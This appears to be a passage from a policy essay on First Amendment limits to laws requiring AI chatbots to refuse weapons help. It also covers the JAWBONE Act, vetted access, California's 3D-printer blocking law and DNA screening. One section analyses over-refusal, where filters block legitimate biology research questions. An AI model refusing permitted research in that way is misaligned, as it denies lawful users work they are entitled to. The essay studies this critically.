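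EPIC, a privacy organisation, announced a congressional briefing on 22 September 2026, titled *AI, Speech, and the First Amendment*. The notice lists Megan Iorio as the speaker but gives no position.

Neither the June 2024 list for SB 1047 nor the September 2025 list for SB 53 includes CDT, the Knight Institute, TechFreedom, the ACLU or its California affiliates, EPIC, FIRE or Cato. These lists record only who wrote to the legislature about a particular bill, so a group's absence is not evidence of its views. TechFreedom's paper on AI speech and the joint court brief by CDT and EFF mention weapons only as something that companies choose to block, which is a separate issue from whether a law should require them to block it.

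One smaller group, the Californian privacy organisation Oakland Privacy, did move towards support. It was listed with EFF under "support if amended" for SB 1047 in 2024, and among SB 53's supporters in 2025. The committee's analysis does not give the group's reasons, but the change at least shows that a privacy group can reject a law like SB 1047 as written and accept one based on disclosure.

In the table, "silent" means that the group takes no position, in its statements on AI laws described above, on whether the law may restrict AI help with weapons. "None registered" means that the group is on neither California list and that none of its statements described above are about these bills.

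| Group | On a law against AI weapons assistance | What it accepts | What it rejects, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFF | Silent | Risk assessment as good practice | SB 1047 as written: vagueness, criminal penalties, users' acts, privacy, neglect of present harms |
| Cato | Silent on weapons by name | Content limits for "enumerated catastrophic harms" | Broader limits and unchecked executive power: collateral censorship, arbitrary enforcement |
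| FIRE | Silent | Existing law, and narrow additions where gaps exist | Broad AI bills: compelled speech, liability for users' acts |
| ACLU | Silent | Existing rules on privacy, consumers and civil rights | Waivers from those rules |
| CDT | None registered | Companies' own refusals, as editorial choices | None registered |
| EPIC | None registered | None registered | None registered |
| Knight Institute | None registered | None registered | None registered |
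| TechFreedom | None registered | None registered | None registered |

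## Company refusals, identity checks and controls on materials

An AI company can refuse to help with a weapon even if no law requires it to, and it can ask users who they are before it answers sensitive questions. A government can require that a tool block certain uses, or control the materials needed to make weapons. None of these measures makes it illegal to share information, but lawful users can still lose access, privacy or anonymity.

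### Refusals by the company

A user has no First Amendment claim when a chatbot refuses a request, because the company is not the government. CDT and EFF count a developer's rule against CBRN instructions among its editorial choices, and the tech industry group NetChoice says that private platforms have a "clear First Amendment right" to make such choices. A law that forced a chatbot to answer questions about nerve agents would therefore be easier to challenge on First Amendment grounds than a company's refusal to answer them.

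Refusals can still obstruct legitimate research. Even if a filter wrongly blocked only 1% of harmless microbiology questions, a graduate student who asked 50 of them a day would be refused about every other day. In Zhang and colleagues' study of on-screen biology tasks, the models refused some of the participants' requests, but that does not show how often working scientists are refused. Switching to another chatbot would help the student only if its filter were different. If the few companies with the best models all blocked the same questions, their rules could affect research almost as much as a law would, without any review by a court.

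### Government pressure and the JAWBONE Act

Officials may ask a company to tighten its filters, as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked journals to cut the bird-flu papers, but they may not coerce it. People whose speech is removed because of such coercion have trouble winning in court. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The JAWBONE Act* (2026), a one-page summary of a bill on such coercion, lists several obstacles. Plaintiffs must show that the government caused the suppression, and companies are reluctant to accuse the government. Congress has not authorised damages, so a lawsuit may become pointless once the official leaves office. Officials' messages to companies are also often secret. *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case about pressure on social media platforms during the COVID-19 pandemic, failed because the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs had no standing to ask for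 an injunction, so it never decided whether officials had coerced anyone (Calvert, *The JAWBONE Act*, 2026).

Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the *JAWBONE Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in June. As introduced, the bill would forbid federal agencies and employees to coerce broadcasters, online platforms or AI providers into suppressing or changing speech that the First Amendment protects. For AI systems, this includes altering or removing what they generate. Coercion includes threatening or merely implying an unfavourable action. Courts would consider, among other things, the message's tone, the agency's power over the company and whether the official said the message had no legal force. Injured people could sue for damages even if the company had resisted the pressure. Agencies would also have to log many of their messages to these companies.

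The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights* lists FIRE, the ACLU, the Knight First Amendment Institute and CDT, but not EFF, as supporters of the Cruz-Wyden bill against government jawboning. The Knight Institute's *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* (2026) distinguishes persuading a company, which officials may do, from using threats or regulatory power to suppress protected speech. A group can support the bill for that reason and still want chatbots to refuse weapons questions.

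The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 10 on 16 September. Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, worried about the bill's effect on AI safety. The bill makes an exception for investigations and law enforcement, but there are no federal AI standards to enforce. She said that an Energy Department employee who asked a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium could therefore be sued. Cruz disagreed with her interpretation but promised to work with her on how the bill applies to AI. The committee voted 15 to 13 against her amendment to remove the bill's references to communications with AI providers.

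Biology would be a better example than uranium for Cantwell's argument. Under the bill, a request is coercion only if it carries at least an implied threat, and uranium enrichment is one of the few subjects with its own federal secrecy law, the Atomic Energy Act. Biology has no such law. If a health official threatened to end a company's federal contracts unless its chatbot stopped discussing how bird flu spreads between mammals, someone could sue the official, because much of that information is in published articles. The official would have no immunity, even if he sincerely believed that the First Amendment did not protect the answers, and the bill's supporters would want that result.

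A harder case is an official who finds a serious flaw in a chatbot's safeguards and privately urges the company to fix it quickly. If his agency has power over the company, the company's lawyers may see a threat he did not intend. He could say that the message has no legal force, but he might decide it is safer to send nothing. An exception for warnings about CBRN weapons would make that less likely. Cruz would probably worry that officials would stretch the exception, since he says they use an "expansive and phony pretense of safety or national security" to suppress opinions.

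The bill would not have helped much in two earlier disputes over AI. It covers only federal officials, so it would not apply to Missouri's attorney general, who sent OpenAI a threatening letter that FIRE criticised. The export order against Anthropic came from a federal department, but the government could defend it as enforcement of federal law if it proved that the enforcement was lawful and did not violate the First Amendment. The order would then not have to appear in the log either.

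### Identity checks and vetted access

A company can check who its users are so that it can help biologists, such as the graduate student, without giving the same help to anonymous strangers. In a typical vetted-access scheme, researchers tell the company their name, employer and purpose. The company loosens the filters for approved accounts but continues to watch for misuse.

Credentials show that someone has a lawful use for information, but not that the person is harmless. The proposals to share the bird-flu details only with approved readers had the same weakness. Vetting also favours people backed by a recognised institution. A freelance journalist investigating a laboratory accident may have good reason to ask detailed questions but no employer to vouch for her.

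Vetting also creates a record of named people and their questions about pathogens, which investigators could demand and thieves could steal. People who know about the record may stop asking. The Constitution does not forbid a private company from keeping such a record, but a law that required identification could be challenged as unconstitutional. The Supreme Court struck down the postcard rule in *Lamont* partly because many people would hesitate to put their names to a request for communist propaganda. A law that made everyone show identification before asking a chatbot about infectious disease would deter people in a similar way. The government could more easily defend a check that applied only to detailed laboratory help, because people could still ask most questions anonymously.

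Civil-liberties groups have objected to identity checks in other settings. FIRE's John Coleman opposed requiring people to identify themselves before using an AI system, and EFF opposed SB 1047's checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing power. In *Tomorrow's U.S. Senate Vote*, EFF's India McKinney (2026) also called four Senate bills, including the CHATBOT Act, "censorious and privacy invasive". These objections were all to legal requirements, not to a company's own scheme for vetting biologists.

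Identity checks could also make it easier for officials to restrict access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users that way in June 2026, Americans would have kept their access, but the government would have faced less domestic pressure to lift the export order.

### Blocking built into 3D printers

A California law, AB 2047, may require 3D printers, which are general-purpose machines, to refuse certain jobs. This makes it a useful comparison with a law requiring chatbots to refuse weapons questions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 26 September 2026, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026). 3D printers build objects in layers from a digital design and can make guns without serial numbers. A printer covered by the law would have to check every file with an algorithm before printing and refuse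 files for firearms and for parts that turn a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun.

The requirement may never take effect. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), requires California's Department of Justice to check every quarter, starting by July 2027, whether the standards body ASTM International has published standards showing that such blocking is technically feasible. If so, the department has two years to write rules, and a ban on selling printers without the technology begins a year after that. A standard that the department approved in July 2027 could lead to a ban by mid-2030, and one approved in June 2029 to a ban by mid-2032. If ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029, the department may stop checking.

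Everytown for Gun Safety, the bill's sponsor, argued in a letter that California's existing laws rely on prohibition and deterrence, whereas blocking would stop people from printing the guns at all. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis of the June version, quotes the letter. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, cited Everytown's figure that recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024. The percentage does not show how many guns were recovered, and a small starting number can easily produce a large percentage rise. But the individual cases are serious. Everytown's *Leading the Way* (2026) describes an 18-year-old in San Jose who had 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in his bedroom. Everytown also said that the blocking technology already exists, in which case the feasibility condition should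 cause little delay.

EFF opposed the bill early on. In April it called the blocking software "censorware" and warned that a database of forbidden gun parts could easily expand to cover copyrighted designs or political speech. In June it argued that the technology would block lawful prints without stopping anyone determined to make a gun, and that scanning every file could expose a business's unreleased designs. EFF also says on a campaign page that "algorithms can't detect intent".

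Over the summer, legislators removed some of what EFF opposed, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show. The table compares EFF's objections with the law Newsom signed.

| EFF's objection | Final law |
|---|---|
| A crime of disabling the blocking software | Removed |
| A state database of banned designs | Not required, though developers may keep a library of gun files for building and testing blockers |
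| Limits on reselling older printers | The June version exempted many private resales. The final text does not, but the department may add exceptions |
| Scanning of every print job | Still required if the mandate takes effect |
| Special treatment for the film industry | Kept, for printers used only to make props |

The legislature also removed a protection for lawful users. The June version required standards for acceptable rates of false positives, which are harmless files that the printer blocks. The final text lets the department decide whether to set such standards, so the department could set a strict standard for catching gun files and no limit on false positives.

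The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought it unclear whether the First Amendment covers the blocking requirement. The algorithm arguably just directs a machine, and the printing it prevents is already illegal. But the committee also called it "a new step" to put a limiting device on machines that can make much more than guns. The California Rifle & Pistol Association opposed the bill and said it imposed prior restraints.

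A law requiring chatbots to refuse weapons questions would be harder to defend under the First Amendment than the printer law, because a refusal withholds information. The printer law restricts the making of an object, and the owner of a blocked printer can still read the design. Dangerous files may also be easier to recognise than dangerous questions. Software can compare a file with gun designs already circulating online, but a question about growing a virus may come from a vaccine laboratory.

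Some of EFF's objections to the printer law are weaker when applied to chatbots. Scanning what people print at home would be a new form of surveillance, whereas a hosted chatbot has to process whatever its users type. Chatbot users also sometimes explain what they want an answer for, while a printer receives only a design. EFF is probably right that skilled people would get round a blocker, but it might still stop a teenager who doesn't know how, just as a chatbot's refusal might stop a novice.

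EFF's fear that the blocking system would spread to other subjects applies at least as strongly to AI. A law on weapons answers would let officials help decide what a chatbot must refuse, and a later legislature could add abortion or protest tactics to the forbidden subjects. Legislators could limit that danger by specifying the forbidden assistance in the statute and giving officials no power to extend it. They could also copy California's feasibility condition and let a refusal rule take effect only after independent tests showed that filters could stop dangerous help without blocking much legitimate research.

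### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists often order custom-made DNA from companies. A company that screens its orders compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it checks who the customer is and what the DNA is for before deciding whether to ship it.

Screening DNA orders works the same way whether a customer got the plan from a library, a colleague or an AI model. It also raises fewer free-speech problems than limiting what an AI model may answer, because selling a material is conduct rather than speech. Screening reduces customers' privacy, since they may have to explain their orders and a sequence can reveal unpublished research. But this affects only people who order DNA, a much smaller group than the people who ask chatbots about biology.

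The federal government has used its spending power to encourage screening. In a 2024 framework, it told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen. President Trump directed officials to revise or replace that framework in his May 2025 order on dangerous research. A funding condition does not bind buyers who use private money, but a statute could require every American supplier to screen, whoever the customer is.

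A legislator who doubts that AI models are dangerous can still support controls on materials, because those controls also work against people who never use AI. Representative Zoe Lofgren criticized SB 1047 for addressing "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignoring harms that AI already causes. Wiener (2024), who wrote the bill, replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that it was about tangible dangers, such as models that help people create new pathogens. He quoted Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected models to be able to do this soon and said that "today we cannot defend against those things".

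Esvelt's warning is also a reason not to rely on DNA screening alone, since a list of known dangers protects less well against new ones. Suppliers in other countries may not screen, and screening does nothing about chemical weapons. Many chemicals and laboratory tools also have so many ordinary uses that sellers cannot treat every buyer as a suspect.

Safeguards on AI models have gaps too, which is an argument for using them alongside DNA screening. Suppose a chatbot's filters stop 90% of attempts to make a biological weapon and DNA screening stops 90% of the rest. Only 1% would get past both. The real share would probably be higher, because someone skilled enough to get past the filters is more likely than most people to get past the screening.
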